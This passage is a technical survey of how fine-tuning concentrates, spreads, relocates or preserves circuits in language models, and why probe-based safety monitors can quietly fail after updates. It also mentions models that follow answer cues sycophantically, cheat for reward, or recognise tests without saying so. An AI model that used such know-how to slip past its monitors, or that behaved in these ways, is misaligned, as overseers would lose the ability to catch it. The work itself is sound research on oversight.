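# How fine-tuning changes where a language model computes a behaviour, and what this does to internal monitors

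## Circuits, probes and the ways training can change them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers train the model on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They do this to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse to help with a poisoning. Fine-tuning also changes the numbers inside the model, and some safety tools depend on those numbers. One such tool is a monitor that checks whether the model's internal state at a chosen place resembles the state that goes with a harmful request. Its builders chose the place by studying one version of the model. If the developer then fine-tunes that version, the behaviour may move to fewer, more or different parts of the network, or stay where it was,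 and the monitor may or may not keep working.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe one layer like this:

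h(out) = h(in) + Attention(h(in)) + MLP(h(mid)), where h(mid) = h(in) + Attention(h(in))

The attention module consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between tokens. Each head gives every token in the text so far a weight, takes a weighted mix of information from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. Barez and colleagues associate MLP blocks with transforming information and recalling facts. GPT-2 small, an old model still used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

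Since every component only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus all the contributions. A researcher can therefore change one contribution, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see what happens to the output.

### Finding the parts that carry a behaviour

An activation is the set of numbers that a model component produces on a given input, and activation patching replaces it with the numbers from a different input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) illustrates subject-verb agreement with two prompts: "The book on the table", which calls for a singular verb, and "The books on the table", which calls for a plural one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides the patching procedure into three runs. The researcher runs the first prompt and stores every activation (the clean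 run), then does the same with the second (the corrupted run). In the third run, the researcher feeds in one of the prompts again but replaces a single component's activation with the one stored from the other prompt.

Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, because the behaviour should suffer if it is. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In both cases, the component's causal effect is the change in a chosen score. Suppose the score is the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural one. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when head 5 gets the corrupted activation, head 5 has an effect of −0.5 on that prompt.

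Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it, often by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Setting it to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, which breaks the output for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) swaps in corrupted activations for this reason. Ablation can also understate a component's role. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on GPT-2 in which some heads contribute very little until a researcher ablates the heads that normally perform the task, and then take over that task. A small drop after ablation can thus mean either that the component did little or that it did a lot but other components compensated for its removal.

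A circuit is the set of components and connections that is enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers call it faithful if the model still performs the behaviour when they replace the activations everywhere else. The standard example is indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this in GPT-2 small to a circuit with 26 attention heads, largely by hand. Later methods score every connection (edge) automatically and keep the highest-scoring ones. Most estimate the scores from gradients, because measuring them exactly by replacing activations (patching) is slow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) say exact patching takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt. Senthil Kumar counts 43,993 candidate edges in Qwen3-4B,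 a small model by present standards, so patching them all on a thousand prompts would take nearly 88 million runs.

### Directions, probes and AUROC

Many properties of a text appear in a model's activations as a direction, a fixed vector along which the activations shift when the property is stronger. The dot product of an activation with that vector measures the property. A much-studied example is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also caution that a direction that steers a behaviour may not be the only internal structure behind it.

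A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to learn a weight for each entry of the activation vector. Its score is the weighted sum of those entries, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A probe that works well shows that the information can be read at that layer, but not that the model uses it to produce its behaviour. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

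Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three harmful prompts score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If an update to the model adds 2 to every score, the order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But a monitor with an alarm threshold of 3.5 flagged none of the harmless prompts before the update and flags one of the three afterwards. The false-alarm and detection rates at the chosen threshold make up the monitor's operating point, which AUROC does not measure. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that false alarms rose steeply after some real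 updates while AUROC hardly moved.

### Four things fine-tuning can do to a circuit

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed. For each chosen weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers for it, or 0.8% as many. Activations still change throughout the later layers, because the added matrices alter their own layer's output and therefore the input to every layer after it.

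As for where the behaviour sits afterwards, there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented figures for a model with ten heads. Each entry is a head's share, in percent, of the total causal effect on some behaviour, and the behaviour is equally strong in every row. (Real effects rarely add up so neatly, since heads interact and back each other up.)

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Fewest heads reaching 80% |
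|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 30 | 4 | 24 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Concentrated | 1 | 62 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Distributed | 9 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Relocated | 28 | 3 | 22 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Unchanged | 3 | 29 | 4 | 25 | 2 | 18 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Before training, heads 2, 4, 6 and 8 carry most of the behaviour. Monitoring only heads 2 and 4 would cover 54% of the effect before training, 92% after concentration, 25% after distribution and 7% after relocation. Counting heads is not enough to detect relocation, because the count in the last column is 4 for both the unchanged and the relocated circuit, even though the relocated circuit's main heads are 1, 3, 7 and 9. Real cases can also combine these changes, with a circuit both shrinking and moving in the same training run.

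### Where a behaviour is computed and where it can be read

The table covers which components compute the behaviour, whereas a probe depends on the direction along which the result appears in the residual stream at the probe's layer. Either can change without the other, though people often conflate them.

Suppose that head 2 adds 4 units along a direction *u* whenever a request is harmful. A probe a few layers later reads *u* and raises an alarm at 3. Fine-tuning then hands the job to head 1, which adds the same 4 units along the same direction. By any circuit map the behaviour has relocated, yet the probe still reads 4 and works as before. (It would fail if the job had gone to a head in a layer above the probe, because the signal would then enter the stream too late.)

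Alternatively, head 2 still performs the same function, but training rotates its output by 60 degrees and the later layers adjust to the new direction. The behaviour and the list of important heads are unchanged, but the probe's reading falls to 4 × cos 60° = 2, which is too low to trigger an alarm. A new probe trained on the changed activations would find the rotated direction and could work well.

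So an old probe may stop working even if the circuit stayed in place. If the probe still works, that is only weak evidence about the circuit. A direction may remain readable even after the behaviour has stopped depending on it.

### Circuit maps vary even when the model does not

To show that fine-tuning moved a circuit, researchers map the circuit before and after and compare the maps. But two maps of the same model can also differ considerably. Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 100 resampled sets of prompts for each task and leaving the weights unchanged. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges. A score of 0.56 in a before-and-after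 comparison could therefore result from resampling the prompts alone.

Error in the gradient estimates explains only part of this. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects on GPT-2 small, an edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The choice of method can reduce overlap between circuits more than the choice of prompts. On one task, overlap was 0.086 when they changed how scores were combined across prompts and what replaced a removed activation. They suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and most of their own circuits did not reach it.

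Prompt wording also affects which circuit is found, though the evidence on how much is less consistent. Wu and colleagues found circuits for single prompts and saw that they grouped by sentence template. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups with almost no edges in common. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, got an overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased their prompts, probably because they averaged over a whole dataset before selecting edges, which hides differences between templates. A fair comparison uses the same prompts, metric and estimator on both versions of the model.

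Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a second circuit for indirect object identification, penalising the reuse of edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each did the task with 100% accuracy when all other connections were set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Because the search was designed to find dissimilar circuits, this overlap doesn't show how much circuit maps ordinarily vary between searches. But the result weakens any claim of relocation that rests on circuit maps alone, because a search could find the first circuit before training and the second one after, even if the model had both all along.

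A better test is to check what the circuits do. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the same copying task, and varied only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges found for only one kind of token also helped with the others. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of performance in every model but the smallest. The same procedure could detect a real difference when there was one, since in small transformers they had trained to follow two separate rules, it found two circuits that differed in both function and structure.

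For fine-tuning, this suggests running the old circuit in the new model and the new circuit in the old one, and saying that the computation has moved only if the swap fails. The test has to keep only the edges that circuit discovery selected. The common shortcut keeps every outgoing edge of a selected component, and Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

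### Monitors in use

The internal monitors that companies run are mostly probes and feature readouts, which track how strongly some learned pattern is active, rather than full circuit maps. Google DeepMind is the best-documented case. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed with Gemini. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds only a little arithmetic, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of having a second language model judge each request. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to such a model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the model alone, though with wide error bars. The probes were weakest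 on unfamiliar input. Those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and attackers who adapted to the probes still often got through.

Anthropic has gone further towards reading activations as text with the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model appeared to recognise a test without mentioning it. The company now also runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, they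 are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

In the same update, Anthropic's interpretability team moves away from its older goal of a complete mechanistic account of a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, had announced a similar change there. Outside the large labs, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes meant to catch, in real time, models that cheat to obtain a reward. Such a probe, like a text translator, is fitted to the activations of one version of a model at particular layers. When fine-tuning rearranges a circuit, the monitor detects the change only to the extent that it alters those activations.

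## Circuits that stay in place: entity tracking and answer cues

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Shaham and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to follow what a text has said about the things it mentions. Each of their prompts lists seven objects in seven boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. For example, a prompt that begins "The lamp is in Box K, the spoon is in Box R" might end with "Box K contains the", which the model should complete with "lamp". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The pretrained model Llama-7B got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to entity tracking.

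To find out what had improved, the researchers first traced the circuit in Llama-7B. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards through the heads that feed into them. Dropping heads that contributed less than 1% left 72 of the model's 1,024. Some of these heads compute the right box's position in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object. Patching supported this account. When the position-carrying heads received activations from a prompt about the third box, the model tended to output the third object in its own prompt's list, even though the two prompts shared no boxes or objects.

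The team then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Old 72 heads alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

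Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% at most, so the old circuit clearly still works in the new models. The last column slightly overstates how well it works, because Goat-7B gained 16 points over Llama-7B and the old heads alone reproduce only 7 of those points. The circuit stayed in place but also spread across more heads. When Prakash and colleagues mapped the two arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained almost all of the original 72, and the extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

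### Patching from one model into another

To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which moves activations between two models on the same prompt rather than between two prompts in the same model, as ordinary activation patching does. They run the fine-tuned model and store the output of one group of heads. Then they run Llama-7B on the same prompt and replace the same heads' output with the stored values, while the rest of Llama-7B runs with its own weights. If Llama-7B answers more questions correctly, those heads' outputs carry some of the improvement.

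Patching the outputs of the heads that fetch the object from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to theirs. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped a good deal. These results show that the original and fine-tuned models still encode the information compatibly. If training had rotated what these heads write, the patching would have failed, and a probe fitted to the original model might have failed too. The results don't show that the fetching heads themselves improved most, because their output also includes any improvements made by earlier heads.

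This was one task in one model family, as the researchers acknowledge, and circuits do migrate on other tasks. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, added more kinds of training and a second task, which tests whether a model follows a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts what it has memorised. They compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), all starting from the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They searched separately for the eight heads, out of 336, that mattered most in the starting model and in each trained model they examined, and at least seven of the eight were always the same.

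The direction that separates following the passage from following memory hardly turned either. DPO raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 58% to 96% on text like its training data, while the direction's cosine similarity with the original stayed at or above 0.968. At that similarity, a reading taken along the old direction would lose only about 3% of its size. Adding the old direction to the activations of the model without DPO training recovered 35% of DPO's gain without measurable side effects, so the direction accounts for part of the improvement and other changes may account for the rest.

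Gupta and Gupta warn that shared heads alone prove little, because unrelated tasks can share them too, so they ran the same search on a memory-recall task, which shared none of the eight heads. They also point out that their starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so their experiment can't show whether the heads date from pretraining.

### Eight heads and four kinds of cue

A language model that can answer a multiple-choice question will often abandon the right answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Many people blame such sycophancy on alignment training, in which human raters may reward agreement. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed the behaviour from pretrained models through successive stages of training. (Prakhar Gupta is the first author of this study and of the one on memorised facts, so the two are not fully independent.)

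They define a cue as any text that points to an option without giving evidence for it. Besides the user's suggestion, they used three other cues: an invented earlier answer presented as the model's own, an irrelevant remark about a wrong option, and a worked example that answers the same question incorrectly. A flip is a question that the model gets right without the cue but answers with the cued wrong option when the cue is present.

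To find the heads responsible, they took one head at a time and replaced its output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many flips this reversed, then patched the top eight together on flips that they had held back. The eight heads reversed 92% of these flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, and random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. (The Llama figure is slightly generous, since a fifth of its test flips had also helped to choose the heads.)

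Gupta and colleagues tested whether the eight heads form a shared circuit or four separate pairs, one for each kind of cue. They chose the heads using three kinds of cue and patched them on the fourth. In the two models they tried, patching them still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips, which is good evidence for a shared circuit. The circuit may be less compact in larger models. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest model in which they looked for the heads, patching the top eight reversed only 44% of flips, and patching the top sixteen reversed 58%.

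The role of each head is less certain. The researchers divide the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the cued option, and writers, which attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer. But a head may attend to the letter B only because the model is about to answer B. The researchers tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the influence of randomly chosen heads.

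### What assistant training adds

If alignment had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their base-model weights in an aligned model should make it follow cues less. Gupta and colleagues tested this on Tulu-3-8B, an assistant model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base, using the version from the end of its supervised stage. For three readers and three writers, they copied in the base model's query weights, which determine what a head attends to, and its output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. The model chose the cued wrong option on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and on 81% to 82% after it.

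This null result is informative because copying weights can change the behaviour. Copying the first twelve layers of the assistant model into the base model raised the rate of the behaviour from 21% to 90%. But a transplanted head still receives its input from the other layers of the aligned model. The test therefore rules out the query and output weights of these six heads as the source of the difference, though alignment may have changed the input they receive.

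A second line of evidence comes from comparing prompt formats. On questions that both versions of Llama-3.1-8B could answer without a cue, the base model flipped on 75% in plain text and Meta's instruct version flipped on 58%. In the chat template that assistant models use, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, the base model never flipped and the instruct version flipped on 48%. The chat result alone would suggest that the model acquired the habit in alignment, but it rests on only 40 questions because the base model gets few right in that format. Across six models in plain text, alignment significantly reduced flips in four and may have increased them in one.

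So the base model has the heads and follows cues, but not in chat format. A small amount of training is enough to change that. After the researchers fine-tuned the base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, it chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts in chat format. The figure after Tulu's full supervised stage, which used 939,000 examples, was 80%. Patching the eight heads found in Meta's instruct model reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had nearly the same effect on behaviour, although patching the eight heads reversed a smaller share of the flips (37% to 58%).

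Even without further training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's cue-following rate from 22% to 69%. On a separate set of questions, the same text without the role markers caused no flips among those the model could answer. Cue-following in chat can therefore be a side effect of learning what an assistant conversation looks like, or just of having an example in the prompt. This makes it harder to map a base model, because the relevant heads are present but would appear almost inactive in tests that use the later product's chat format.

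### Swapping attention between training stages

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, another model series from the same institute, have public checkpoints (saved versions) after each stage of training. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raises the probability of the cued option. This effect grew from DPO to the end of reinforcement learning in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple testing. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, where reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model. The increases were modest, for example about 7 percentage points in both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on a set of cues of varying strength.

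To find where the increase comes from, the researchers swapped attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each token so far) between the DPO checkpoint and the final checkpoint. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and stored the patterns from six middle layers, just below the lowest layer with a reader head. Then they reran each checkpoint with the other's patterns in those layers and its own parameters for everything else. For suggested answers, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level, in both models and in both directions.

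The researchers had decided in advance that the six layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as any comparison set outside the middle and reader layers. Tulu failed this test because some random sets included layer 17, which holds the main writer head, and moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the chosen layers did. The team then excluded layer 17 and drew twenty new random sets for each model, none of which moved as much as 30%. This suggests that the rest of the network has a smaller effect, but the team chose the exclusion after seeing the failure and tested it on the same questions. In Tulu, the increase can evidently be shifted through the six middle layers or through layer 17 alone, so "six middle layers" only loosely describes its location.

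The circuit also matters much less outside multiple choice. When a user stated a belief before an open trivia question, patching the heads reversed 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 7% and 5% for the best random sets. Patching had a larger effect when a user merely challenged a correct answer, reversing 75% of retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama. Gupta and colleagues list thirteen criteria they had set in advance and did not meet, which is a reason to treat the finer details as provisional.

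In a side analysis, they picked the head that attends most to the cue in each of 15 checkpoints from five models. Its attention to the cued letter had a correlation of 0.96 with cue-following. When they instead picked the head in the pretrained model and kept it for the later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47, though that figure rests on ten checkpoints. The measure is also crude, because it partly picks up the answer the model is about to give. Still, a monitor that relies on a single head chosen before training can fail even when the circuit stays in place.

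### Wrappers over intact abilities

Fine-tuning can also seem to remove an ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that in such cases fine-tuning usually leaves the ability intact and adds a wrapper, a small transformation often found in the later layers. If the pretrained model computes *f*(*x*), the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is the wrapper.

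Their main example is a small transformer that learns to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tune it to count *b*, on strings in which *b* always occurs exactly once more than *a*. The simplest solution is to keep counting *a* and add one, and several tests suggested that the model did something like this. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the count of *a* and damaged the count of *b*. Linear probes could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. Retraining the model to count *a* took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned to do so.

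These results depend on a low learning rate, which means the weights move only a little at each training step. The wrappers were clearest at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, when the old ability helped only through the shortcut, the probes recovered the old count less accurately.

To test more natural text, Jain and colleagues took small models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After 30 steps of training to include twists again, the models put a twist in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. However, the fine-tuning had not always suppressed twists much, since one model still put a twist in 69% of its stories before this retraining.

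A probe in the layers before the wrapper can still read the old ability accurately, which is useful for finding out what the model could do. But it would be misleading about what the model will do, because the later layers now turn the same information into a different output.

### How preference training reduces toxicity

Preference training seems to make more diffuse changes. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers, less toxic. For each prompt they had a harmless continuation *y*₊ and a toxic one *y*₋, and training minimised

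loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊) / π₀(*y*₊)] − β log [π(*y*₋) / π₀(*y*₋)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a continuation, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, β is a scale factor, and σ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the harmless continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one, compared with the starting model.

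An MLP neuron has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. From the residual stream *x* it computes an activation *m* = *f*(*k* · *x*), where *f* is a nonlinear function, and adds *m* times *v* to the stream. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose value vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Nearly all the model's weights, including these vectors, barely changed during DPO, but the neurons became less active. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons had together shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. When they made the keys of seven toxic neurons ten times larger, the toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its value before DPO (0.453).

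They also contrasted their results with the late, localized wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, and suggested that preference training spreads its changes thinly because it discourages departures from the starting model. They did not test this conjecture by removing that constraint.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) is a reply to the original study, whose first author, Andrew Lee, is also a co-author of the reply. If DPO works by quieting toxic neurons, quieting those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect. In four pretrained models, the team set the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to the activations they have after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

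The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the others increased it, with a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points along or against the toxicity direction and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups, about 239,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, came close to DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two. The patch can exceed DPO's effect because it leaves out the neurons whose shifts increased toxicity. The sorting assumes that toxicity lies along a single direction. When the team tried several directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons counted as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another.

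Both studies find that the weights barely change and that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text, so they disagree less than it first appears. Turning seven neurons up tenfold shows that they can produce toxicity, but not that DPO prevents it by turning them down. The patching by Yang and colleagues tests this more directly. A monitor built on the toxic neurons would detect lower activation after DPO, but in these four models that decrease accounts for between a fortieth and a quarter of the drop in toxicity.

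## Circuits that move: fifteen tasks followed through fine-tuning

In the experiments on entity tracking and answer cues, models kept using the same heads after fine-tuning. But in *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed circuits through training on a wider range of tasks, and they argue that circuits shift during ordinary fine-tuning, so circuits identified beforehand are a poor guide to the trained model.

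They were interested in locate-then-update, a training practice that relies on such maps. A model that learns a new task often gets worse at others. To limit the damage, a developer finds the components that matter most for the new task, then trains only those and freezes the rest (keeps their weights fixed). Researchers use this to edit single facts and to remove knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. But if unrestricted training would have moved the task to components outside the chosen set, freezing those components prevents the move. Locate-then-update therefore depends on the important components staying important, as does a monitor attached to them.

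### Three measures of change

Chen and colleagues count each weight matrix as a component, with four matrices per attention head and two per MLP block. For each edge between two components, they patch the connection and record how far the output changes. The size of that change is the edge's effect, *I*. Circuit Distance adds up how much the effects differ between the original weights θ and the weights θ′ at some later point in training:

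CD = Σ | *I*(edge, θ) − *I*(edge, θ′) |, summed over all edges

They scale the result by the largest range of effects observed, so that tasks with different output scales can be compared.

Circuit Stability describes one version of the model at a time. The researchers draw two random subsets of a task's data, each containing a fifth of it, and rank all edges by their effect on each subset. The stability is the correlation between the two rankings. They take a high correlation as a sign that the model has settled on one way of doing the task.

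Circuit Conflict measures how far two tasks compete for the same components. Chen and colleagues turn each circuit into a logical formula about the components it needs, then use a solver to find the smallest set of clauses from the two formulas that cannot all be true together. The size of that set is the conflict. They do this because counting shared components would exaggerate the competition, since sharing a component does little harm if another can do the same job.

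The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and observed the circuits 20 times per epoch. Their 15 datasets range from sentiment classification and Boolean logic to factual recall. They used eleven as the task to be learned in at least one experiment, and the other four only as tasks to be preserved. The main runs cover five target tasks, each trained together with OpenBookQA, a set of science questions on which the model was supposed to stay unchanged.

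### Attention changes more than MLP blocks

In the main runs, the distance was consistently larger for attention components than for MLP components. Chen and colleagues link this to the usual split, in which attention carries out skills and MLP blocks store facts. To test this, they compared two skills with two fact datasets in Mistral-7B. One skill was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. The other was reversing a list. Distances in the table are in units of 0.00001.

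| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (skill) | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 24 |
| Reverse (skill) | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 34 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 15 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 18 |

The distance for attention is two to three times that for the MLP blocks in every row, but some of this gap may arise because there are more attention matrices. Each layer of Mistral-7B has 32 heads, which gives 128 attention matrices by this definition and only two MLP matrices. A sum over edges would be larger for attention even if every edge changed equally. The tiny values suggest that the researchers averaged in some way, but they don't describe how.

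Comparing the rows avoids this problem, and the skills did change more than the facts. However, they changed more than the facts in the MLP blocks too, and the model learned more on the skills, as the last column shows. Either the amount of learning or the type of task could explain the difference.

Circuits also changed on tasks the model could already do. From each of three tasks, Chen and colleagues selected 500 questions that Mistral-7B answered correctly, so its starting accuracy was 100%. The attention distance still averaged 0.97, compared with 1.64 on three tasks where the model started below 40%. Accuracy on the selected questions fell by 3 to 7 points, so the circuits changed without any improvement in performance. On indirect object identification, 500 training examples changed attention about as much as 100,000 did, with distances of 1.57 and 1.50.

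### Located components against random ones

If the early map is a good guide to training, training the components it identifies should work better than training others. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B in three ways: training every weight, training only the 800 components that circuit discovery ranked highest, and training only 800 random components with the same ratio of attention to MLP. Eight hundred components is about a fifth of the model's total.

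On arithmetic, training only the located components or only random ones worked better than training the whole model, but the located components did no better than the random ones. As the number of trained components varied from 500 to 4,000, accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with located components and between 72% and 75% with random ones. The benefit apparently came from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

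Chen and colleagues attribute the tie to the early map, which leaves out many components that the task will need later. That is possible, but the tie would also occur if almost any 800 components were enough to learn arithmetic. In that case, the tie would be weak evidence of where the circuit ended up.

They got a better result with a circuit map made after fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned the whole model and mapped the circuit it ended with, then went back to the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. On arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both the target task and OpenBookQA. The method can't serve as a shortcut because it requires finishing the training first, but the result suggests that the later map contains information that the earlier one lacks.

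### Unlearning facts and unlearning a skill

Studies of unlearning and fact editing often report that located components do much better than random ones, which seems to contradict the arithmetic result. Chen and colleagues suggest that those studies mostly deal with facts. If factual circuits sit largely in MLP blocks, and MLP blocks change little, then circuits located before training will still be roughly right afterwards.

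They checked this by making Mistral-7B unlearn either the induction skill or the biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They measured forgetting as 100% minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention as accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | all | 68.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
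| Biology | random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Biology | located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | all | 87.3% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | random | 95.2% | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | located | 95.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 |

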